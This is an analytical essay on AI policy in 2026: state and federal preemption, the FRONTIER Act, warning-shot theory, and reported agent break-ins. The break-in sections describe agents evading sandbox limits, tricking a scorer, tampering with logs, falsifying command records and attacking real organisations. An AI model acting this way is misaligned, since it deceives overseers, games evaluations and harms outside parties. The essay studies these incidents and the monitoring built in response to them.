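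Under a deal like this, Congress would protect children in return for limiting the states' power over AI, which would be policy substitution within a single law. How much power the states lost would depend on the wording. Blackburn's office said its version would displace only state laws covering the same subjects as the package. *US House child safety plan shows movement on preemption, 'knowledge'* (Whitford, 2026) reported later that month that House Republicans seemed to have made real concessions on preemption in their own package of children's bills. The House had passed a children's online safety package by mid-July, according to *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (Felix Miller, 2026).

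Child safety can therefore help the campaign for preemption. An exception for children's laws gives child safety groups less reason to oppose preemption, and a package of children's bills gives undecided legislators a reason to vote for it.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on catastrophic risk. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate. This requirement resembles the market of licensed private regulators that Leicht favoured, although he had proposed it for near-term harms.

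The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest and most comprehensive federal regulation of the industry proposed so far.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps build a weapon, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. The deaths of a hundred teenagers, one at a time, after talking to a chatbot would not meet this definition. Soares and Joseph Miller present the teen deaths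 and a future catastrophe as results of the same problem, but the bill's drafters put them under separate laws.

Google similarly wants a special regulator for frontier AI and would leave more familiar harms largely to existing law, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. To protect children, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* recommends a federal law requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not sentient and to direct users to help if they ask about self-harm. Google has thus accepted some frontier regulation in principle, which complicates Leicht's account that companies offer child safety to avoid other regulation. However, a single federal regulator might suit Google better than regulation by 50 states.

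Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas listed in part (a): what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they manage those risks, and reports of incidents such as losing control of a model. The savings clause in part (c) exempts certain kinds of state law, including laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harm by AI, and it names age verification and parental controls.

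Trahan's office says the section is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which legislators had already passed, although the word "new" might seem to leave existing state laws alone. Trahan has since proposed changing part (b) so that a state could keep any law more protective than the federal one. The table compares the two versions.

| What a state might require | FRONTIER Act as introduced in July | Trahan's November proposal |
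|---|---|---|
| Parental controls or age checks | Allowed | Allowed |
| Independent audits of risks to children | Allowed | Allowed |
| A published plan for catastrophic risks | Barred | Allowed if more protective than federal law |
| Independent audits of catastrophic risks | Barred | Allowed if more protective than federal law |
| Reports to the state about losing control of a model | Barred | Allowed if more protective than federal law |

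Under the July version, Utah could still require HB 286's child protection plan, but it couldn't require the public safety plan where that dealt with catastrophic risks. The same companies would instead have federal duties, some of which go further than HB 286 did. A state that found those duties too weak could do little about it, though it could keep strengthening its rules on parental controls.

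The savings clause might also help states in a way its drafters did not intend. Another exception in part (c) lets states regulate how companies and individuals use AI, provided the rules don't impose duties on developers over how they train or evaluate a model. The exception for minors has no such condition, so a state could try to require developers to test or retrain models to protect children, and some of those tests might be useful for other purposes. This would be close to what Weiss hopes for. A court might still reject a law that used children as a pretext for regulating catastrophic risk.

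Trahan released an outline of her changes on 19 November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to them by the end of the month and that Trahan may go ahead without him. According to the roundup, the new version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build its next models with little human involvement. Trahan's position is stronger than it was in July because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. More than half of voters in that election said in NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

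### Whether child safety laws displaced frontier laws

News of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents came just before the FRONTIER Act appeared. Anything legislators did after that news may have been a response to the break-in, so the months before it are better evidence of how the teen cases affected frontier AI laws.

Frontier AI laws advanced in those months, while legislators across the country were also working on children and chatbots. California had enacted SB 53, and New York had enacted the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the Illinois law requires third-party audits, which the California and New York laws do not.

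In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on 4 June, a long draft that included rules for frontier developers. It would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. Despite the draft's exception for general state laws, Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, said it traded away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection.

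The FRONTIER Act came out of that draft. Its preemption covers fewer subjects, but Section 9 has no three-year limit. Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter, cited the break-in when the bill was introduced, in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The break-in may have helped win support for the bill, but it can't have prompted a detailed text whose main ideas had been public since June. Bullock thinks officials' attitudes to AI risk had already changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

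None of this suggests that the teen cases were the main reason for frontier laws or the main obstacle to them. The companies were also campaigning against state laws before they made their fixes. On 21 August 2025, five days before the Raines sued, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) described OpenAI, Meta and Google as pushing the White House and Congress to block state regulation. Teen safeguards may have given the companies a better argument for preemption, and Chalfant (2025), in *Uncommon bonds*, described such measures as a possible bid to ward off federal rules.

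A frontier bill that fails after a chatbot bill passes is weak evidence of substitution, because most AI bills fail anyway. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law:

131 / 1,134 ≈ 12%

A frontier bill with average odds would fail about 88% of the time, even in a state that had never discussed chatbots. Suppose, for illustration, that 25 states each considered one. About three bills would pass at average odds, and one or two would pass if children's laws halved those odds. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small, so a count of frontier laws can't rule out even a large effect.

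Researchers could learn more by asking legislators why they gave up on a frontier bill, or by comparing similar states that passed chatbot laws at different times. California's two chatbot bills offer a kind of natural comparison, but there isn't one as clear for frontier bills.

Colorado is only an apparent exception. In 2026 it passed its chatbot law and replaced its broad AI Act of 2024 with a weaker one. But it rewrote the older law while facing suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The older law also dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, not catastrophic risk. In Connecticut, the governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though a trade group asked him to veto it.

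In Congress, children's bills have moved faster than the FRONTIER Act. A Senate bill introduced in April by Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz would require companies to build "family accounts" through which parents control how children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). This is close to turning OpenAI's parental controls into law, as Leicht predicted. The House passed its children's package before the FRONTIER Act existed as a separate bill. In September the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte blamed the slow process and said he and Trahan had split the June draft into 11 bills because it would have gone to as many as eight committees. He hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces might be combined for a vote in December.

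## What strategists expected of warning shots, and how the teen cases compare

Long before the Raines sued OpenAI, people worried about catastrophic AI risk were arguing about how the world would react to an early AI accident. Many hoped for a warning shot, an AI incident short of catastrophe that persuades people a catastrophe is possible. Others thought this hope was naive. Advocates who cite the teen deaths treat them as a kind of warning shot, and the older debate had already covered many of the ways a warning shot could fail.

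### What counts as a warning shot

Strategists usually pictured a warning shot as an AI pursuing aims of its own and being caught before it did too much damage. A system that runs a company might embezzle money and hide it from the owners, or a model might copy itself to an outside server so that nobody could replace it. A badly built machine that injured people would not have qualified, because a warning shot was supposed to show people an AI deceiving its owners in pursuit of something the owners didn't want.

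Strategists disagreed about whether a warning shot has to happen in the real world. Some would accept a model that deceives researchers in a laboratory, while others count only a model already in use that causes obvious harm because its aims are wrong. The Raine case might meet this stricter test, but only if the parents' account is true and the cause was a failure of alignment rather than a company's decision to make its chatbot flattering.

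Other definitions don't depend on the AI's aims. A researcher at Soares's institute suggested defining a warning shot as an event about as sudden as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at least a tenth as shocking and deadly, which would mean roughly 300 deaths at once. Another definition depends only on the reaction, and a warning shot is convincing if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development afterwards. The teen cases fall far short of both. The second definition is also useless for prediction, because an event counts only once it has persuaded most policymakers.

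The closest match to the teen cases comes from an online discussion in the days of GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT. One researcher estimated the chances of incidents of different severity, assuming that AI improved steadily and that nobody had solved the problem first. The researcher gave 90% to incidents comparable to ordinary crimes, such as an AI helping minors find online shops for drugs and alcohol, 60% to incidents with major damage, and 20% to a failed attempt to take over the world. So at least one strategist expected chatbots to harm minors in roughly this way, and expected people to become much more careful as a result. Another participant thought only something like a failed takeover would have a large effect.

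### Who expected them to work

One reason to expect warning shots is that companies replace their AI models every few months, so a model with unwanted aims might act early and clumsily rather than lose its chance. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so a model might overestimate what it could get away with. Governments tend to regulate after something has gone wrong, and a failure that voters have seen may persuade politicians who won't act on a forecast.

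Sceptics answer with the example of a mutiny. Sailors who plan to seize a ship keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain may get no warning even though their strength grows gradually. If AI systems learn to hide their aims and judge their chances before they learn to take over, their first serious attempt might succeed.

This argument doesn't apply to the teen cases. Nobody claims that GPT-4o was hiding harmful intentions until it could act on them, and a fault that a model doesn't hide will show up early. But for the same reason, the deaths are poor evidence of the strategic deception that these theorists feared most.

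Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that warning shots will work. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall that around 2010 some people were sure the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, and they describe the response as more or less "a collective shrug". Their list of ignored warnings already includes the chatbots that fed users' delusions, so Soares had little reason to think that the Raine case would change minds by itself.

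Their main reason is that danger may not grow in visible steps. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence, they point out, does something odd that experts can explain away, rather than destroying a tenth of the planet. A system powerful enough to remove all doubt would also be powerful enough to defeat humanity. Any disaster that people survive will therefore probably involve a much weaker AI, and companies can cite it as a reason to continue. Suppose a terrorist tricks a model into helping with a biological weapon. The company could say that the model wasn't smart enough to notice the trick and that the solution is to build a smarter one.

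Yudkowsky and Soares also point to COVID-19. Some biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and other experts had warned for years that such a virus might leak from a laboratory. Experts still disagree about whether a leak started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility alone should have been enough to ban the riskiest research, yet in August 2025 that work was still going on around the world, largely without restriction.

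The researcher who proposed the comparison with 11 September was more pessimistic. He guessed that a warning shot in 2023 would have an 85% chance of making no major difference, a 12% chance of making things a lot worse and a 3% chance of making them a lot better, though he called such numbers very unreliable. He argued that fear is only one of many things people have to get right. Frightened governments might pass bad rules that are hard to undo, or decide that such a powerful technology deserves more investment.

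The founder of PauseAI US, the American counterpart of Miller's group, objects to allies who talk as if warning shots will rescue their cause. She finds it callous to hope for a disaster, and she expects most disasters to end in confusion. If an AI that controlled hospital equipment killed intensive-care patients because it concluded they would be better off dead, one hospital would blame a power cut and another a faulty update. Much of the public would have moved on before investigators found the cause. She thinks a disaster serves as a warning only to people who already know what it would mean and what to do about it, so campaigners have to do the same slow work of persuasion whether or not one comes.

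That fits what political scientists say about "focusing events", sudden events that draw attention to a problem and give prepared groups a chance to push their policies. It is also the best defence of what Soares and Miller are doing. If people need an explanation before an event can alarm them, someone has to supply one, and the teen deaths are an opportunity to do so.

### What forecasters said

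In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, asked 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to work out why they disagreed. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that after eight weeks the median concerned participant put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

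Both groups also considered what they would think if warning shots occurred by 2030. One question was about "escalating" warning shots, two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. Participants answered it twice, first in about ten minutes and later after about an hour's work. The table gives the medians.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Chance of existential catastrophe if it happens | If it doesn't |
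|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | Concerned | 17% | 32% | 22% |
| Warning shot | Sceptics | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots, ten-minute answer | Concerned | 9% | 37% | 23% |
| Escalating warning shots, ten-minute answer | Sceptics | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots, one-hour answer | Concerned | 5% | 17% | 23% |
| Escalating warning shots, one-hour answer | Sceptics | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

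In their quick answers, the concerned group said two mass killings would make catastrophe more likely, but after an hour's work they said the killings would make it less likely. Either answer makes sense, because the killings would show that AI is more dangerous than people had thought but might also frighten governments into acting. Members of the group disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. One put the chance of extinction after such events at 90% and another at 6%.

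The sceptics' answers are more discouraging for anyone who relies on the teen cases. Even after two mass killings by AI, the median sceptic would put the chance of catastrophe at only 1.3%. That is 13 times the original figure, but a few suicides linked to chatbots should move the same person much less. The sceptics said they wanted a demonstration of dangerous abilities that confirmed the theory. For example, they would go to 1% if testers found that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, none of which the teen cases demonstrate.

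More recent forecasts suggest that a larger AI accident is quite likely. In a survey from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about an event by 2050 in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the general public. If such an event does happen, both expert groups thought there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. For the experts, that implies a chance of roughly:

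0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16% by 2031

They most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks and errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Separate suicides over several years would not count, however many there were. The public thinks such an accident is much less likely than the experts do, so it might surprise voters more than it would surprise government advisers.

### Sydney and the easily patched bug

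In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, told a New York Times journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened other users. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five exchanges, because the chatbot tended to go wrong in long ones.

About a year and a half later, the essayist Gwern Branwen used the episode to argue that there will be no warning shots. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* he calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". After a chatbot threatened people, one observer concluded that companies were building systems they didn't understand, while another saw a minor bug that Microsoft could easily patch. So someone who promises to worry about AI once there is a warning shot hasn't committed to being convinced by any particular event.

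Gwern thinks people will usually choose the comforting conclusion. A weak AI that tries to manipulate or threaten someone looks incompetent and even funny, like a small child threatening to kill an adult. Adults laugh at the child because they know nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody knows this about AI. Each time nothing terrible follows, people get more used to the behaviour and take it as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. Investigators of industrial accidents often find a long series of earlier incidents that everyone had learned to ignore.

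Gwern also argues that Microsoft's patches fixed nothing fundamental. People had written so much about Sydney online that later models learned the character from their training data. In 2024, users could still get something like Sydney from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had not yet been trained to be polite. But a model that can imitate a famous chatbot doesn't necessarily share its faults, so this is weaker evidence than the original outbursts.

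The teen cases differ from Sydney because people died, and nobody finds them funny. By Gwern's definition they are not warning shots, since nothing bad happens in a warning shot. At most, they could be a warning about some larger disaster. Yet people can still see them as an easily patched bug. Microsoft shortened Sydney's conversations, and OpenAI added parental controls and retrained its model, so each company could describe what happened as a fault in a new product that it had since dealt with.

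Gwern's argument has a weakness that also affects advocates. If calling an event a "warning shot" is a conclusion, so is Soares's description of Raine's death as "the seed of a problem", and some bugs don't point to a larger problem. People could settle the matter by agreeing in advance what would count, as the forecasters tried to do in 2023, although Rosenberg and colleagues warn that even this may not be enough. When asked whether an AI will resist shutdown, someone who already fears AI may picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture something that counts only on a technicality. Their answers may differ because they are imagining different events.

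### Accidents as signals

Accidents that kill the same number of people can cause very different amounts of alarm. In an influential 1987 article on risk perception, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that the public reacts both to the harm an accident does and to what it seems to reveal about the future. A train crash may kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because everyone thinks they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign that worse is coming. When Slovic and his colleagues asked people which accidents would serve as such warnings, people tended to choose those involving technologies they dreaded and thought nobody understood well.

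His best-known example is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. It killed nobody at the time, but the whole American nuclear industry faced stricter rules, higher costs and stronger public opposition afterward. Electricity companies had already been cancelling reactors for several years, so the accident was only one cause of the industry's decline.

This suggests that a few deaths could be enough to alarm people about AI, provided they see it as unfamiliar and poorly understood. Soares encourages that view when he says developers grow these systems without being able to read them. The Raines' lawsuit encourages the opposite view, because a company that could foresee the harm must have understood its product fairly well. That may make people angrier with OpenAI but less afraid of the technology.

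A successful fix should also weaken the warning, because it suggests that engineers understand the system after all. Even a strong warning may not persuade people of as much as advocates want. Three Mile Island made people fear a worse reactor accident, but the obvious fear after the Raine case is that a chatbot will harm another teenager. To conclude that AI could also cause human extinction, people have to accept a theory about why both would happen.

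### Grading the teen cases

In 2026, some supporters of a halt to superintelligence set out eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action. They graded possible disasters, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or a cyberattack on a power grid, and concluded that a warning shot might well never produce an adequate response. They did not grade the teen cases, so the grades below apply their criteria to those cases.

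| Criterion | What it requires | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Pass | Several teenagers have died, although OpenAI disputes ChatGPT's role in Raine's death |
| Timely | It comes early enough for governments to act | Pass | Garcia sued in October 2024, and legislatures have had time to respond |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Pass | Bereaved parents told Congress what had happened to their children |
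| Sudden | It happens quickly enough for people to share a moment of shock | Fail | The harm built up over months of conversation, and the lawsuits have arrived over two years |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to make them reconsider | Uncertain | Few parents expected this from a homework tool, but complaints about technology and teenagers are old |
| Attribution | People see AI as the cause, and AI progress as part of it | Uncertain | Chat records show what the AI wrote, but the Raines blame OpenAI's choices and OpenAI points to Raine's history |
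| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Fail | The lawsuits and most of the new laws are aimed at particular products |
| Response availability | A good policy is ready, with influential supporters, and the first policies people tried have failed | Uncertain | Parental controls and chatbot bills were ready, but it isn't yet clear whether they have failed |

Some of these grades are debatable. Someone who thinks parents were shocked could give the teen cases a pass for unexpectedness. The teen cases do better on attribution than a pandemic would. Investigators might never learn whether AI had helped create a virus, whereas OpenAI's own software counted the messages in which Raine discussed self-harm.

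The criteria are also very demanding if an event has to meet all of them. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of meeting each one, and the chances are independent. Its chance of meeting all eight is then:

0.8⁸ ≈ 17%

In reality, the chances of meeting each criterion are not independent, since a sudden disaster is also more likely to be visceral. California and New York passed laws on frontier AI without any event that clearly met all eight criteria. The teen cases' failures on these criteria are a serious problem for Soares, who wants a worldwide ban, but less serious for Miller, who wants outside testing.

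### Anger at a product

The failure on backlash is the most important in the table because the teen cases did make people angry, at OpenAI, Character.AI and, above all, GPT-4o. A claim that a product is defective assumes that the company could have made a better one. Owners of a car with faulty brakes want the manufacturer to fix the brakes and rarely ask it to stop developing cars.

Companies can even use this kind of anger as a reason to keep developing AI. The people who drew up the eight criteria expect companies to respond to an AI-assisted cyberattack by saying that defenders need better AI. In the teen cases, companies could reply that newer models are safer than GPT-4o, and a parent could reasonably conclude that progress in AI had removed the danger.

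That conclusion is only partly right. Much of the improvement came from extra training on conversations with people in distress, which OpenAI could also have given to an older model. Age prediction and alerts to parents don't require a more capable chatbot either. So the safeguards give OpenAI a good reason to keep working on safety, but little reason to build a more powerful model.

Anger at a product can spread to the technology, as it did after Three Mile Island. Advocates have some basis for encouraging this, because companies train GPT-4o's successors in broadly the same way. Anger about harm to children may also help protect wider regulation. In the Senate, child safety groups helped defeat a ten-year ban on state AI laws that would also have threatened laws on frontier AI. But these groups wanted to protect children, and the ban's other opponents had their own reasons, so the vote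 doesn't show that the teen cases had turned anyone against AI development.

### A remedy within reach

A crisis gives politicians a reason to act quickly, and they tend to choose a policy that is already written and looks easy. That gave narrow remedies a clear advantage after the Raine lawsuit. OpenAI could promise parental controls within a week, and California's Senate had already passed a chatbot bill. No legislature could pass a worldwide ban on superintelligence, even if most of its members wanted one.

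Officials can respond to a crisis with a policy they already had ready, even if it doesn't follow logically from the crisis. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the United States overthrowing the government of Iraq in response to the attacks of 11 September, although Iraq had little to do with them. Some American officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an excuse. By the same reasoning, a law on frontier AI has little to do with a teenager's account settings, but that may matter less than whether officials who want the law have a bill ready. California had such a bill, SB 53, in the autumn of 2025.

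Companies can also act before governments do. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert saw an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block or limit the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasters who expected this to take longer argued that when companies hold back voluntarily, governments don't feel they need to step in. This is the policy substitution that Leicht feared, applied to frontier models.

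The last criterion also includes whether the first policies people tried have failed. A legislator who has seen parental controls fail is harder to satisfy with more of them. So a failed fix could help the case for catastrophic AI risk, and an advocate might use evidence such as Common Sense Media's tests of parental alerts and age prediction.

But people can respond to a failed fix without thinking about catastrophic risk. If an alert arrives too late, the obvious answer is a faster alert. If teenagers get around age prediction, legislators may require identity checks or ban companion chatbots for minors, as AB 1064 nearly did. These policies are stricter, but they are still about children. A company may also blame the teenager or the parents, as Leicht predicted.

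A failure of retraining would be more relevant, because it bears on how well developers control what their models learn. To show this, outside testers would have to keep finding that OpenAI's models encouraged suicide in long conversations, even after OpenAI had repeatedly trained them not to.

Nobody should hope for such a failure, because it would mean that more teenagers came to harm. But advocates can prepare for one by saying now what result would count as one. They might, for example, name a test of months-long conversations and a rate of dangerous replies that would show retraining had not worked. This would partly answer Gwern's complaint that people decide what a warning shot is only after the event. It would also commit the advocates to accepting a good result as evidence against their argument.

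## The 2026 agent break-ins as a comparison case

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents, while being tested for hacking ability, had broken into the computers of organisations that were not part of the tests. These incidents were much closer than the teen cases to what strategists had pictured as a warning shot. Both companies then announced repairs, so the break-ins are a second case for examining whether a fix makes a worrying event look settled.

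### What the agents did

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

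OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI puts on its products. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead they communicated with each other, got online and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model did most of this.

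OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions except where the report notes it. Six days is a short time to study so much material, and the investigators depended on OpenAI for access to it. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board.

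Early reports said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test answers, but the investigation changed that explanation. The agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers. They spent days trying to trick it, and some tried to tamper with logs. Platformer, a technology newsletter that had repeated the earlier explanation, adds that agents falsified records of the commands they had run. These efforts gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had reached their answers.

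OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin looking through its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations, in incidents going back to April. The company found the break-ins in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. It had told Claude that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor, Claude did have access. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

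The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it, then convinced itself otherwise, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that it was attacking a real company.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to create ways to slow AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

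The letter doesn't mention the break-in, although its timing makes it look like a reaction, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote that it came "in the wake of" the breach. Its stated concern is that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, making progress too fast for people to understand or control. Anthropic had raised the same concern in June when it called for a way to pause, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* says the letter builds directly on that call.

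Employees were circulating the letter before it came out, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Neither Nolan nor Metz and Ghaffary say when the drafting began. It would be hard for people at nearly a dozen rival companies to agree on a text and collect over 1,100 signatures in seven days, so the work probably started before OpenAI's disclosure. The break-in may still have persuaded some people to sign.

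Signing rates give a little more evidence about whether alarm over the break-in was the main reason people signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. If alarm had been the main reason, OpenAI's employees might have been expected to sign at the highest rate. But Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, so its employees might have signed at the highest rate whatever prompted the letter.

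### Pauses, an accord and a refusal

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model learns by trying tasks and receiving a reward when it succeeds. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. On 31 August Anthropic said, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it too had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

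State legislators wanted the companies to go further. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI asked the companies to agree to keep a common pace until progress on alignment and safety had overtaken the race to build more capable systems.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed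 US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

President Trump refused to impose limits. By 14 September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

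The accord could end up substituting for the FRONTIER Act, because it includes some of the bill's requirements without making them legally binding. A senator who dislikes the bill can now say that the companies already have auditors. But Trump had rejected binding limits two weeks before he signed the accord, so he probably wouldn't have accepted such a law even without it.

On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so it may not have been a response to the break-ins, although it also looks like one.

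Congress became more active after the midterm elections. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen members have joined, Lau and colleagues report. The caucus plans to investigate the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants to require companies to report incidents and to let the government block the release of catastrophically risky models. At the end of November these were still plans, and the FRONTIER Act had not passed.

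### A fix that did not hold

In its repairs after July, OpenAI changed both its models and the systems around them, as it had with its teen safeguards. It isolated its test systems more thoroughly and extended its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It also began training models to stop when a task is impossible, to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and to stay within their permissions during long tasks.

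Safeguards outside the model seem to make a large difference. OpenAI built a new test of how often a model tries to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had used the incident to learn what to monitor for.

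A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when a company runs many agents at once. Suppose that 20% of 1,200 agents would attack a system they should leave alone. The percentage is invented, but the number of agents is roughly the number that used the message board. A hundredfold reduction would leave:

1,200 × 0.20 ÷ 100 = 2.4 agents

In July 2026, one agent could leave a message for hundreds of others, so two or three agents might be enough to start the same kind of break-ins. If a chatbot gives one bad reply in a thousand, that reply harms at most the person reading it, so agents that can recruit each other need a much lower failure rate than a chatbot does.

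OpenAI again announced a fix after a harm, but this time it did not claim to have resolved the problem. Seven weeks after the Raines sued, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental-health issues. Five weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it warned that "future incidents may not resemble this one". Outside investigators published their own findings the same day, which would have made a claim of success harder to sustain, and the September incident would have made such a claim embarrassing.

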